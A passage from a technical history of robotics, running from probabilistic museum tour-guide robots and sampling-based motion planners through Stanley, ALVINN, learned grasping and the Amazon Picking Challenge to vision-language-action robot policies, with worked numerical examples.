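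Rhino could not detect many of the exhibits. Light from its laser passed through glass cases, sonar glanced off them, and some metal plates lay below its lowest sensor. A robot that relied only on its sensors, as Brooks's robots did, would have driven into them. Rhino's collision avoidance therefore added obstacles from the map to those it could sense. This meant that safety depended on the robot's position estimate, since a robot half a metre from where its program places it may hit a case it cannot detect.

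The visitors made that estimate difficult. At times more than a hundred people surrounded Rhino and blocked most of its sensors. Some deliberately stood in its way to drive it out of the exhibition area towards a staircase. An ordinary Bayes filter would have mistaken the people around it for walls, so Rhino used only readings that made its estimate more certain. Burgard and colleagues report that this selection worked in crowds where the ordinary filter would have failed. The danger is that a robot confident of the wrong position will also reject the readings that contradict it.

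Rhino's software combined ideas from symbolic planning and behaviour-based robotics. It had a map, a path planner and a symbolic planner for the tour. Its 20 modules ran in parallel without a central clock, and the robot could operate with some of them missing. Burgard and colleagues traced this decentralised design to behaviour-based robotics, and noted that modules in behaviour-based systems were usually much simpler. They also kept collision avoidance on the robot, so that it still worked when the radio link to the other computers failed.

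In 1998 Rhino's successor, Minerva, worked for two weeks in a Smithsonian museum in Washington. Thrun, Beetz and colleagues (2000) report in *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva* that it travelled more than 44 km at up to 163 cm per second, twice Rhino's top speed. Minerva built its maps from its own sensor data instead of starting from a hand-drawn plan. Neither museum had been altered to help the robots navigate, as Shakey's rooms had been.

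### Planning with random samples

Path planning for arms had a different problem, the enormous size of a six-joint arm's configuration space. Computing its forbidden regions was slow, but checking a single set of joint angles was easy, because a program only had to work out where the links were and test whether they overlapped anything. In the 1990s several researchers built planners that used only these checks, at randomly chosen points.

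Lydia Kavraki, Petr Švestka, Jean-Claude Latombe and Mark Overmars published the best known of these, the probabilistic roadmap, in 1996:

1. Choose a set of joint angles at random. Keep it if the arm touches nothing there, and otherwise discard it.
2. Repeat until there are enough points, often some thousands.
3. Try to connect each point to its nearest neighbours by a straight line in configuration space, checking for collisions at small steps along the line. Keep the connections that are free.
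4. To plan a motion, connect the start and the goal to the nearest points on this roadmap in the same way.
5. Search the roadmap for the shortest chain of connections between them.

The planner needs to do the first three steps only once for a given set of obstacles. In the experiments by Kavraki and her colleagues, these steps took a few dozen seconds, and the planner then found each path in a fraction of a second.

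If the obstacles change often, building a complete roadmap for every motion is wasteful. In 1998 Steven LaValle proposed the rapidly exploring random tree, which starts from the robot's present configuration:

1. Choose a random point anywhere in configuration space.
2. Find the point of the tree that is nearest to it.
3. Take a short step from there towards the random point. If the step causes no collision, add its end to the tree.
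4. Repeat until the tree reaches the goal, then follow the branches back to the start.

The second step makes the tree spread quickly. Suppose a tree has filled the first 10 m of an empty hall 100 m long. Nine out of ten random points lie beyond its tip, and the tip is the nearest part of the tree to each of them, so nine steps out of ten extend the tree into new space. If the program instead stepped in a random direction from a randomly chosen point on the tree, most steps would stay in the part it had already explored. A step can also follow the physical limits of the robot, such as a car's inability to move sideways.

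An exact planner finds a path if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. The sampling planners gave up this guarantee. If a path with some clearance exists, the chance that they find it approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, but if none exists they run until someone stops them. They also slow down at narrow gaps. If every path has to pass through a gap that takes up one ten-thousandth of the space, the chance that no sample lands in it is

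`0.9999^1,000 ≈ 90%` for 1,000 samples

`0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.7%` for 50,000 samples

The first paths that sampling-based planners find are often jerky and far from the shortest, so a second program usually smooths them. For most arms, the easier search was worth this drawback because typical scenes leave plenty of room. But the planner still needed a geometric model of everything the arm might hit, a requirement that had kept systems like Handey out of kitchens.

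### Planning with uncertain outcomes

The preimage planners of the 1980s required a plan to succeed despite any errors within fixed bounds. LaValle and Hutchinson (1998), in *An Objective-Based Framework for Motion Planning under Sensing and Control Uncertainties*, described planning with such errors as a game between the robot and an opponent called nature, which chooses the errors. If nature may choose any errors within the bounds, the planner must prepare for the worst, as in the older method, but if nature chooses with known probabilities, the planner can look for the best average result.

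Bounds are easier to specify than probabilities, and a guarantee is valuable where failure would have serious consequences. But many tasks have no guaranteed plan, even though a plan that succeeds nine times out of ten may exist. LaValle and Hutchinson added that the chance of success is not enough to judge a plan by, because even a robot whose errors make it move completely at random will eventually reach many goals. Their planner therefore also considered factors such as the time needed. It computed approximate answers on a grid, since exact ones could not feasibly be computed, for the reasons theorists had found in the 1980s.

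Sensing errors also make planning harder. In a Markov decision process, the robot knows the present state completely, and only the results of its actions are uncertain. Leslie Kaelbling, who had helped to program Flakey at SRI, said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Leslie Kaelbling*, that she thought this a poor model for most problems because the robot usually does not know the state. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the robot chooses actions using probabilities like those from a Bayes filter. It can then decide, for example, to go and look at a door before trying to drive through it.

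Such plans take a great deal of computation. The ring corridor has only ten positions, but even with each probability rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 92,378 ways to spread the probability over them, and a complete plan needs an action for each. Most robots of the period therefore estimated their position with probabilities and then planned as if the best estimate were true. Minerva's path planner went a little further by preferring routes near walls and other recognisable features to shorter ones across open floor, where the robot was more likely to lose track of its position.

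### Stanley in the desert

In 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars for a robot vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in ten hours without help. The best entry travelled 7.3 miles, according to Thrun in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*. On 8 October 2005 DARPA repeated the race over 132 miles (212 km) for twice the prize. Twenty-three vehicles started and five finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg from Stanford University, was the fastest, finishing in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds at an average of 19.1 miles per hour.

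Two hours before the start, each team received the course as a list of 2,935 points with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. No vehicle had to choose a route across the desert. As Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, put it, the race mainly tested road finding and obstacle avoidance at high speed. Their program divided the work as follows:

| Method | What it did in Stanley |
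| --- | --- |
| Estimation | Tracked 15 values, including position, velocity and orientation, 100 times a second; tracked the edges of the road |
| Learning before the race | Set the numbers in the obstacle test; set how far to slow down on rough ground and how soon to speed up again |
| Learning during the race | Updated the range of colours that counted as drivable ground |
| Planning | Chose among small sideways shifts from a precomputed path, ten times a second |
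| Rules written by hand | Turned the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands |

The obstacle test combined estimation and learning. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the program marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 cm. But an error of half a degree in the vehicle's estimated tilt moves a point 30 m away by

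`30 m × tan 0.5° ≈ 0.26 m`

so a flat road could appear to have a wall across it. In one data set the simple test marked 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles.

The team noticed that the false heights grew with the time between the two measurements, because the tilt error drifted. They wrote a probability model of this drift that gave less weight to a height difference the further apart in time the two points were measured. To set the model's parameters, a person drove the car over clear ground. The program treated the strip under the car as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles, then adjusted the parameters to separate the two. On new data the error fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. Thrun and colleagues report only the combined effect of the drift model and the fitted parameters, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

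Stanley's lasers reached only about 22 m, which was enough for driving at 25 miles per hour. A camera could cover 70 m, but the colour of a desert road changes with the light, the dust and the surface. Stanley's vision program adapted to these changes, unlike that of DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle. It recorded the colours in the camera image of a patch of ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, then looked for the same colours further ahead. When the car drove from pavement onto grass, the program adapted in less than a second.

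Stanley's camera system could not identify the grass as drivable in advance, so the team used the camera only to set the speed. If the camera found no clear road for 40 m, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on its lasers. The team estimated that without the camera, Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, and a Carnegie Mellon vehicle might have won.

The planner was geometric and looked ahead only 15 to 25 m. It compared possible shifts to the left or right, some gentle and some sudden, rejected those that would make the car skid, and scored the rest for obstacles, for leaving the corridor and for distance from the middle of the road. A formula written by hand then steered the car along the chosen path:

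`steering angle = ψ + arctan(k × e / v)`

Here *ψ* is the angle between the car and the path, *e* is the car's sideways distance from the path, *v* is its speed and *k* is a constant. With *k* set to 1 per second, a car that is parallel to the path but half a metre off it turns its wheels by 14 degrees at 2 m per second and by 3 degrees at 10 m per second.

Stanley still made some of the same kinds of mistakes as earlier robots. Early in the race, its laser data stalled 17 times, for up to 1.1 seconds. The program assigned the wrong times to the late readings and added nonexistent obstacles to the map. In four cases Stanley swerved to avoid them, once onto the bank beside the road. The probability model allowed for drift in the measured tilt but not for timing errors. Because the program continuously rebuilt its map and path, each error delayed Stanley only slightly, and it still won the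 race.

The team described Stanley's architecture as related to Gat's three layers, but without the symbolic planner. It also resembled Shakey's, since information flowed one way, from sensors to maps to a planner to the motors. Brooks had blamed this design for the slowness of the early robots. It did not make Stanley slow, because Stanley had far faster computers, ran about 30 modules at once and planned only a few seconds ahead.

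DARPA had kept the task narrow. Nothing on the course moved except the other vehicles, and officials paused slower vehicles before faster ones passed them. Stanley could not drive in traffic or distinguish tall grass from rocks.

### Estimation and learning

This work, often all described as probabilistic robotics, includes both estimation and learning. An estimator such as the Bayes filter uses motion and sensor models written by a person to work out facts that change from moment to moment, such as the robot's position. Learning produces the model, or at least the numbers in it, from examples. Rhino tracked its position by estimation. Moravec and Blackwell's nine sonar parameters and Stanley's road colours were learned, as were the neural networks that had steered vehicles at Carnegie Mellon since the late 1980s.

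Researchers using probabilistic estimation adopted the planners' internal map, which let a robot plan a route to somewhere out of sight. They followed Brooks in having robots sense continuously and in testing them in ordinary buildings full of people. This combination addressed complaints from both sides, since a map with probabilities can remain usable after a bad sensor reading and a robot with a map can find its way back.

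Learning had more in common with Brooks's distrust of descriptions written in advance. Stanley's programmers did not specify what a road looks like. The program described the road only as ground with the same colours as the safe patch just ahead, much as Pengi had referred to "the opponent closest to my character". But the results went into a speed controller and a map used by a planner, so the learned parts belonged to a design that planning researchers would have recognised.

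The Bayes filter also needs a usable sensor model. For a sonar or laser, an engineer can write down roughly how probable each distance reading is when a wall is 2 m away. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of numbers, so nobody could write down how probable each image is when a mug is on the table. Robots that had to recognise and pick up ordinary objects therefore needed more than nine learned parameters or a list of colours.

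## Learning to see and grasp from examples, 1989 to 2019

Most people can find a mug in a photograph at a glance, but nobody has managed to write rules for finding one from the brightness of the pixels. The brightness varies too much with the light, the viewing angle and the mug. Instead, someone can mark the mugs in thousands of photographs, and a program can look for a function that reproduces the marks.

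### Fitting a function to examples

The programmer chooses a type of function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training example pairs sensor data with a label, the output the function should give. The program compares the function's outputs with the labels and changes the weights to reduce the difference.

Take a steering program with a single weight *w*:

`steering angle = w × offset`

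The offset is the number of pixels by which the centre of the road lies to the right of the middle of the image. In one example the offset is 10 and the driver steers 4 degrees to the right. In another it is −20 and the driver steers 9 degrees to the left. The squared error over both examples, and its slope, are

`E = (10w − 4)² + (−20w + 9)²`

`slope = 1000w − 440`

The program starts at *w* = 0 and repeatedly subtracts 0.0005 times the slope. *w* becomes 0.22, then 0.33, then 0.385, and approaches 0.44, where the error is smallest. For an offset of 15, which neither example contained, the program then steers 6.6 degrees to the right.

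A neural network takes the pixels themselves as input, so no one has to write the part that finds the centre of the road. It has layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The back-propagation algorithm computes the slope of the error with respect to every weight in one backward pass through the layers. Moravec and Blackwell had used weeks of computer time to adjust nine numbers by trying out small changes, which would be hopeless with tens of thousands of weights.

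A function fitted this way is reliable only for inputs that resemble its training examples, so researchers test it on examples they kept out of training.

### ALVINN

Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, describes a network that steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 1,217 input units:

- 960 for a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels
- 256 for a laser range image of 8 by 32 points
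- one for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image

The 1,217 input units fed a middle layer of 29 units, which fed 46 output units. Of the outputs, 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the last gave the brightness of the road for use with the next image. Every unit was connected to all the units in the next layer, so the network had 1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46 = 36,627 weights.

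Pomerleau trained this first version on artificial road images because he thought it would be too difficult to collect real images of enough different roads. A program with nearly 200 parameters drew the images, so the labels did not come from human driving. After 40 passes through 1,200 of these images, the network's answer was within two units of the correct direction for about 90% of new artificial images. It also drove the van 400 m along a real path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

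Carnegie Mellon's hand-written vision program drove the same path twice as fast, but on a more powerful computer. That program had taken many months to develop and tune, whereas the network trained in half an hour. This comparison slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the half hour does not include the time spent writing the road generator.

By about 1991, training used a human driver instead of artificial roads. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a smaller network with 960 inputs, 5 middle units and 30 outputs, or 4,950 weights. While a person drove the van, each camera image became a training example labelled with the person's steering direction at that moment, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

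The label was a small hill of values centred on the driver's direction. A unit at distance *d* from that direction had the target value

`e^(−d²/10)`

If the driver's direction fell halfway between two units, both had a target of 0.98, and the next two units on each side had targets of 0.80 and 0.54. Nearly identical images therefore had nearly identical target outputs, which is easier to learn than a sudden switch from one unit to another.

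### Why good driving is poor training data

A driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it. When the network sometimes steers the van off course, the camera image is unlike any in its training data, so its next command is likely to be worse and the van drifts further away. Pomerleau had already warned of this in 1989.

If one steering command in 1,000 puts the van somewhere unfamiliar, a network that recovers at once spends an average of about 1 of the next 1,000 commands off course. A network that cannot recover stays off course after its first mistake, for an average of 368 of the 1,000 commands. At the network's rate of 25 images per second, 1,000 commands take 40 seconds.

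Asking the driver to swerve on purpose would have produced the missing examples, along with bad examples of swerving. Pomerleau altered the images instead. His program shifted each one sideways to show the road as it would look from up to 1.75 m to the left or right, in steps of 25 cm. This turned one image into 15. It also corrected each label to bring the van back to the centre. For instance, if the driver was going straight and the shifted image places the van 1 m off centre, an arc that returns it to the centre 20 m ahead has a radius of about

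`20² / (2 × 1) = 200 m`

Hundreds of similar images from a long straight road could also make the network lose its ability to take bends. The program therefore kept a store of 200 examples and trained the network on all of them after each new image. The 15 new examples replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The random replacements gradually removed the driver's own mistakes from the store.

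After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road not used in training. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each steered the van for up to half a mile, until the road ended or reached a difficult junction. According to VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*, ALVINN later drove on highways in light traffic at 55 miles per hour.

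ALVINN could follow a road but could not decide which way to turn at a junction, so Pomerleau was adding a symbolic module with a map. Far larger networks have since replaced ALVINN, but the drift problem affects any robot that learns by copying a person. To reduce drift, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed in 2010 to let the learned program act, have an expert label the situations it gets into, and train it again with these examples added.

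### Finding faces with rectangles

ALVINN produced only one answer per image, but a program that looks for an object in an image has to examine many positions and sizes within it, which was slow on 1990s computers. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), Viola and Jones detected faces in 15 images per second on an ordinary 700 MHz processor. Viola had earlier worked in Brooks's mobile robot laboratory at MIT.

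Their detector moves a square window across the image at many sizes and decides each time whether the window contains a face. It uses features that compare the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One feature, for example, tests whether the band across the eyes is darker than the band across the cheeks. To avoid adding up the same pixels repeatedly, the program first builds a table in which each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left of that point. The sum for any rectangle then takes four look-ups:

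`sum = bottom right + top left − top right − bottom left`

A window of 24 by 24 pixels has more than 180,000 possible features of this kind. AdaBoost, a learning algorithm, picks useful features one at a time. After each choice it gives more weight to the training examples that the chosen feature got wrong, so the next choice favours features that classify those examples correctly.

Nearly all windows contain no face, so Viola and Jones arranged the features in a cascade of 38 stages and discarded a window as soon as it failed one. The first five stages had 1, 10, 25, 25 and 50 features. The whole cascade had 6,061, but only ten were computed per window on average. No single stage has to be very good. If all 38 were equally strict, the cascade would match the results below with each stage letting through 69% of the windows without faces and keeping 99.8% of the faces.

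The training data consisted of 4,916 faces that people had marked in pictures from the web, their mirror images, and windows from 9,544 pictures without faces. From the second stage on, the windows without faces were those that earlier stages had wrongly accepted. The test set had 130 images with 507 faces, and the program examined about 75 million windows. It found 76.1% of the faces when the threshold allowed 10 false detections across the test set, 91.4% with 50, and 93.9% with 167. The best earlier detectors were about as accurate, but the fastest of them took about 15 times as long.

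The detector worked for upright faces seen from the front, which have much the same pattern of light and dark. A mug that can be turned or a shirt that can be crumpled has no such fixed pattern. The learning algorithm could also choose only from a list of rectangle features that Viola and Jones had drawn up. Neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced this detector.

### AlexNet

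Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a deep convolutional neural network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a collection that researchers had gathered from the web and paid people to label. The network, later known as AlexNet, had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, over 1,600 times as many weights as ALVINN had in 1989.

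Five of the network's eight layers were convolutional. A unit in a convolutional layer responds to a small pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. A unit connected to a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 weights, whereas one connected to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels needs 363. Sharing weights also lets the network detect a pattern anywhere in the image once it has learned it in one corner. Later layers combine the patterns found by earlier ones, and the last three layers turn the result into a probability for each category.

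On test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, the network's first choice was wrong 37.5% of the time, and the correct category was missing from its five best guesses 17.0% of the time. In the 2012 contest, a version of it got all five guesses wrong on 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks and back-propagation were more than twenty years old by then, but ImageNet and fast graphics processors had made it possible to train a network this large.

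By 2015 deeper networks had reduced the five-guess error to below 4%, and models trained on images together with text have since replaced networks limited to a fixed list of categories. AlexNet remained useful in robotics for several years because its first layers worked for other tasks. A research group with only a few thousand robot images could start from these layers and train the rest.

### Scoring a grasp

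Naming a mug is not enough to pick it up, because the robot also has to choose a grasp. Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, cite Handey and Brooks's 1983 paper on pick-and-place motions among earlier methods that assumed complete knowledge of an object. The alternative was to fit a function that estimates whether a grasp will work:

`g(I, v) = probability that motion v ends in a successful grasp, given image I`

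A program generates many candidate motions, computes *g* for each and carries out the best. Sampling-based planners for robot arms also tested random candidates, but here the test is learned from data and needs no model of the object.

Pinto and Gupta saw two problems with having people label good grasps by hand. Most objects can be grasped in too many ways to mark them all, and people tend to mark the handle of a cup even though a robot could also hold it by the rim. They had a two-armed Baxter robot try grasps instead. It reached for a random point on a cluttered table at a random angle, closed its gripper and lifted. A force sensor in the gripper showed whether it was holding something. The robot thus produced its own labels, much as Stanley had used its lasers to label road colours for its camera.

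Pinto and Gupta's robot made 50,567 grasp attempts in 700 hours. Only 8% of the 40,287 random training grasps succeeded. They trained a network on these and used it to choose further grasps, and 38% of those succeeded. The failures in this second set were especially useful because they showed where the network wrongly predicted success. Adding about 2,000 grasps chosen by the network helped more than adding 20,000 random ones.

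The network took a patch of the camera image and gave a separate probability that a grasp would succeed at each of 18 gripper angles. Its convolutional layers started with AlexNet's weights. Before the second round of data, it correctly predicted the outcome of 76.9% of grasps on a test set of new objects, compared with 64.6% without AlexNet's weights. On the robot, the final version picked up 66% of new objects and 73% of objects from the training set in new positions. An ordinary sampling-based planner computed the arm's path to the chosen grasp.

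### Looking again during the grasp

Pinto and Gupta's robot took a picture, chose a grasp and carried it out without checking the camera again. If the arm was a centimetre off, or another object rolled into the way, it missed. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, had the robot choose again two to five times a second while the gripper moved:

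1. The network receives the current image and one taken before the arm was in view.
2. The program generates 64 candidate motions, scores them, and generates 64 more around the best six. It does this three times.
3. It also computes the score for closing the gripper at once, without moving.
4. If that score is more than 90% of the best motion's score, the gripper closes. If it is half or less, the gripper rises and moves to a better place. Otherwise it makes the best motion and the cycle begins again.

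For instance, if closing now has a 50% chance of success and the best motion has an 80% chance, the ratio is 0.63 and the gripper moves. If the chances after that move are 78% and 84%, the ratio is 0.93 and the gripper closes.

Between 6 and 14 robot arms made over 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. One robot working at the Baxter's pace would have needed more than 15 months of continuous work. The program labelled the attempts automatically in two ways. It counted a grasp as successful if the gripper stayed more than 1 cm open, and for thin objects it compared pictures of the bin before and after the gripper let go. Each arm's camera was in a slightly different position, and the gripper fingers wore down unevenly. The network had to work despite these differences, so it did not need a measured camera position, which hand-written systems usually required.

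Levine and colleagues compared four methods on new household and office objects. The table gives the share of attempts that failed.

| Method | Robot empties the bin (first 30 attempts) | Objects go back into the bin (100 attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random motions | 72.5% | 69% |
| Hand-designed rules with a depth camera | 50.8% | 35% |
| Learned score, one look before the grasp | 33.7% | 43% |
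| Learned score, repeated looks | 17.5% | 20% |

When the robot looked only once, the learned score did worse than the hand-designed rules in the test where objects went back into the bin. Much of the learned method's advantage therefore came from feedback during the motion, which Brooks had recommended thirty years earlier. The hand-designed rules were also at a disadvantage in the other test, because the depth camera was about a metre away and could not distinguish the small, flat objects left at the end.

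The method with repeated looks also failed less often when trained on more data. Over 30 grasps, its failure rate was 47.5% with roughly the first eighth of the attempts, 25.0% with half of them, and 17.5% with all of them. The network also learned a technique that nobody had programmed, gripping hard objects from both sides but pushing one finger into the middle of soft ones, such as sponges. Levine and colleagues did not expect the network to work on a shelf or with a very different robot, because every training grasp was over a flat surface with the same type of arm.

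### Dex-Net and the planners' geometry

Most laboratories could not afford to run up to 14 robots for two months. In *Dex-Net 2.0*, Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a network without any real grasps. They took 1,500 three-dimensional models of objects and simulated depth images of each one lying on a table. To label the training grasps, they computed which ones should hold, using the same mechanics of contact and friction that grasp planners had used since the 1980s.

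A two-finger grasp can hold an object only if the line between the contact points is within arctan μ of perpendicular to the surface at both points, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, the limit is about 27 degrees. For grasps within the limit, a planner can also compute how large a disturbing force or twist the fingers can resist, and Mahler and colleagues used this measure.

A real robot does not know the friction or the object's position exactly, so they drew many random values for both, and for the gripper's position, and averaged the results. Their friction values had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Judged by friction alone, a grasp 20 degrees from the perpendicular holds in about 91% of draws, and one at 30 degrees in 22%. A grasp counted as good if its average resistance was above a threshold and the gripper did not hit the object or the table.

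This produced 6.7 million examples, about 21% of them good grasps. The network learned to predict the label from the gripper's distance from the camera and a 32-by-32-pixel depth image, centred on the grasp and rotated to align with the gripper. Unlike Handey, Dex-Net needed exact models only during training, so the robot could then grasp objects that nobody had modelled.

Mahler and colleagues compared the network with a method closer to Handey's, which matched the depth image to a stored model and looked up a grasp computed in advance. On eight known objects with awkward shapes, the matching method succeeded 95% of the time and the network 93%, after extra training on simulated images of those objects. The network took 0.8 seconds to choose a grasp and the matching method took 2.6. On ten new objects that the stored models did not fit, the matching method succeeded 52% of the time and the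 network, without the extra training, 80%. In a further 100 trials on 40 household objects, the network succeeded 94% of the time using a more thorough search that took 2.5 seconds.

The network was limited by its sensor and labels. Thin parts of an object were sometimes missing from the depth image, so the gripper tried to close where there was in fact material. Without noise in the simulated images, a version trained only on the eight known objects fell from 83% to 78%, though with 80 trials each, this difference could be due to chance.

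| | Pinto and Gupta | Levine and colleagues | Mahler and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | About 50,000 real grasps | Over 800,000 real grasps | 6.7 million simulated grasps |
| Robots that collected it | One, with two arms | 6 to 14 arms | None |
| Source of the labels | Force sensor in the gripper | Gripper opening and camera images | Grasp geometry |
| Test on new objects | Single objects | Many objects in a bin | Single objects |
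| Success on new objects | 66% | 80% to 82.5% | 80% on 10 objects, 94% on 40 |

The success rates in the last row show that simulated labels could produce a useful grasping program when the mechanics were well understood. A crumpled towel or a bag of loose parts would have been much harder to simulate. The rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the groups used different objects, grippers and amounts of clutter.

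Later work has superseded all three systems. In 2018 a Google group that included Levine trained a grasping network by reinforcement learning, in which the program also learns how earlier motions affect later ones, and reported 96% success on new objects. Since then, much of the research has moved to large robot policies that cover many tasks besides grasping.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Laboratory tests of grasping leave out most of a warehouse worker's job, which includes finding the right product, reaching into a shelf and noticing when something has gone wrong. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest in which robots had to do all of this without help. In the first year, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed products out of the bins of a shelf. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* that about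 half of the 26 teams scored no points. One promising robot failed because its vacuum hose, which its planner did not account for, wrapped around the arm.

The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct products and scored 148 points out of 190. MIT came second with 88. In a survey of the teams, 80% said they had used motion planning, but the Berlin team had not. Eppner, Höfer and colleagues describe the team's robot in *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*. It was an arm on a wheeled base with a suction cup attached to a vacuum cleaner. It approached products either from above or from the side, and in both cases pushed the cup forward until it made contact. Assembly programmers had used this technique, the guarded move, decades before. A network of 26 states determined which feedback controller ran next, and 34 of the 50 transitions between states dealt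 with errors.

The system used learning only to recognise products. Team members outlined the products in training images by hand, and the program collected statistics on each product's colour, height in the bin and distance from the shelf. It then looked for the region of a new image that best matched the target product.

Eppner and colleagues cited Brooks for the view that good models are hard to obtain and feedback can often replace them. Their later tests also showed the limits of this approach. In 120 attempts, the robot picked the right product 85 times. Thirteen failures came from recognition errors, and nine from bulky items that got stuck on the way out. The robot failed every time with a large box that had to be tilted to leave its bin, because none of its fixed motions tilted the box. Eppner and colleagues concluded that this part of the task needed planning. Correll and colleagues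 added that reactive control had been enough for the rest because the shelves held few products and were designed for people to reach into easily.

In 2016 the products were packed more tightly, and a planning robot won. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes the robot's control as sense-plan-act, the design that Brooks had opposed. The team used a neural network for sensing. The network had already learned from a general image collection, and the team trained it further on about 20,000 pictures of the 39 products and some 500 labelled pictures of the shelf and container. It found the products in an image within 150 milliseconds and almost never made a mistake.

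The rest of the Delft program used methods that would have been familiar to Lozano-Pérez. For a rigid product, it matched the depth data to a geometric model, generated grasps from the model's shape and used hand-written rules to discard unsuitable ones. A sampling-based planner had computed the large arm movements in advance. Inside the bin, the program built a path from straight segments and checked it for collisions. For soft products, it skipped the model and placed the suction cup near the centre of the visible surface.

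The robot put 11 of 12 products onto the shelf in just over seven minutes. Taking products off the shelf was harder. The robot managed 9 of 12 and tied on points with a Japanese team, but won because its first pick was faster. Shiny packaging spoiled the depth data that the geometric matching relied on, and in crowded bins the planner often found no collision-free path. Hernandez and colleagues thought their main mistake was making the planner avoid contact with everything except the target. A person would push the other products aside, as the Berlin robot had done.

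The 2017 contest included products that the teams saw only shortly before their runs, so they could not spend weeks preparing training images. An Australian team won with Cartman, a low-cost robot whose arm slid along three straight rails. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017) report in *Cartman* that the robot stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all 9 requested ones in 27 minutes, or about 51 items an hour. Correll and colleagues had put the best robot of 2015 at about 30 an hour, and a person doing a more complex version of the task at about 400.

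Cartman's team also used a neural network to recognise products, and retrained it on a few pictures of each new one. Geometric rules then chose where to place the suction cup. A team from MIT and Princeton won the separate stowing round with a robot that used learned grasp scores. However, people still wrote the sequence of steps for each of these robots, and a hand-designed planner or controller moved the arm.

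## Robot policies trained on large datasets, and the planners that remain, 2019 to 2026

In the years after Amazon's contests, several laboratories trained a single network to recognise objects, choose the next step and move the arm. Such a network is a policy, a function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. ALVINN was already a policy in 1989, but it could only steer. The newer networks also take an instruction in words, so one network can do many tasks.

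### From an instruction to motor commands

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions. It usually starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about images. Google DeepMind's RT-2 introduced this approach in 2023. Language models produce text in small units called tokens. *Large Language Models for Robotics* (2023) explains that DeepMind wrote the robot's actions as text tokens too, so the network could learn to move an arm the same way it had learned to complete a sentence.

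RT-2 described each action with eight numbers, which gave the change in the hand's position and rotation, the opening of the gripper, and whether the task was finished. It divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 10 cm to either side, each step is about 0.8 mm wide, and a movement of 3 cm to the right becomes the number 166. In DeepMind's tests, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations absent from its robot data, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1, which had learned mainly from robot data. RT-2's largest version produced only one to three actions a second.

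Later models predict a chunk of commands at once. A robot with two arms may need seven numbers for each arm 50 times a second, or 700 numbers for one second of movement. RT-2's method would need a token for each number. A newer method called FAST uses fewer tokens by describing how each number changes over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth movement needs only a few slow waves, and FAST gives frequent combinations of wave sizes a single token.

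Tokens still round movements off. Many models therefore generate the final commands by flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a movement. During training, a program takes a real chunk *a* from a demonstration and an equally long list of random numbers *ε*, and mixes them:

`noisy chunk = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ε`

Here *τ* is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the noisy chunk, *τ*, the images and the instruction, and learns to output *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the real movement. On the robot, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the network's output. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its own model, uses five steps, adding 0.2 times the output at each step.

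Suppose half of the demonstrators moved the hand past a vase 10 cm to its left, and half 10 cm to its right. A network trained to output a single movement with the smallest squared error outputs the average, which hits the vase. With flow matching, the result depends on a random starting point. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the starting point is 5 cm to the right of the vase, a perfectly trained network moves that point in five steps to 4.0, 3.3, 3.4, 6.0 and 10 cm to the right, while a point that starts 5 cm to the left ends 10 cm to the left.

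### π0.7

Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a leading model of 2026 from the American company Physical Intelligence. One of them is Sergey Levine, who had worked on learned grasping ten years earlier. The model has about five billion weights, most of them in a vision-language model that Google had already trained. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the action expert, generates the movements. The system works as follows:

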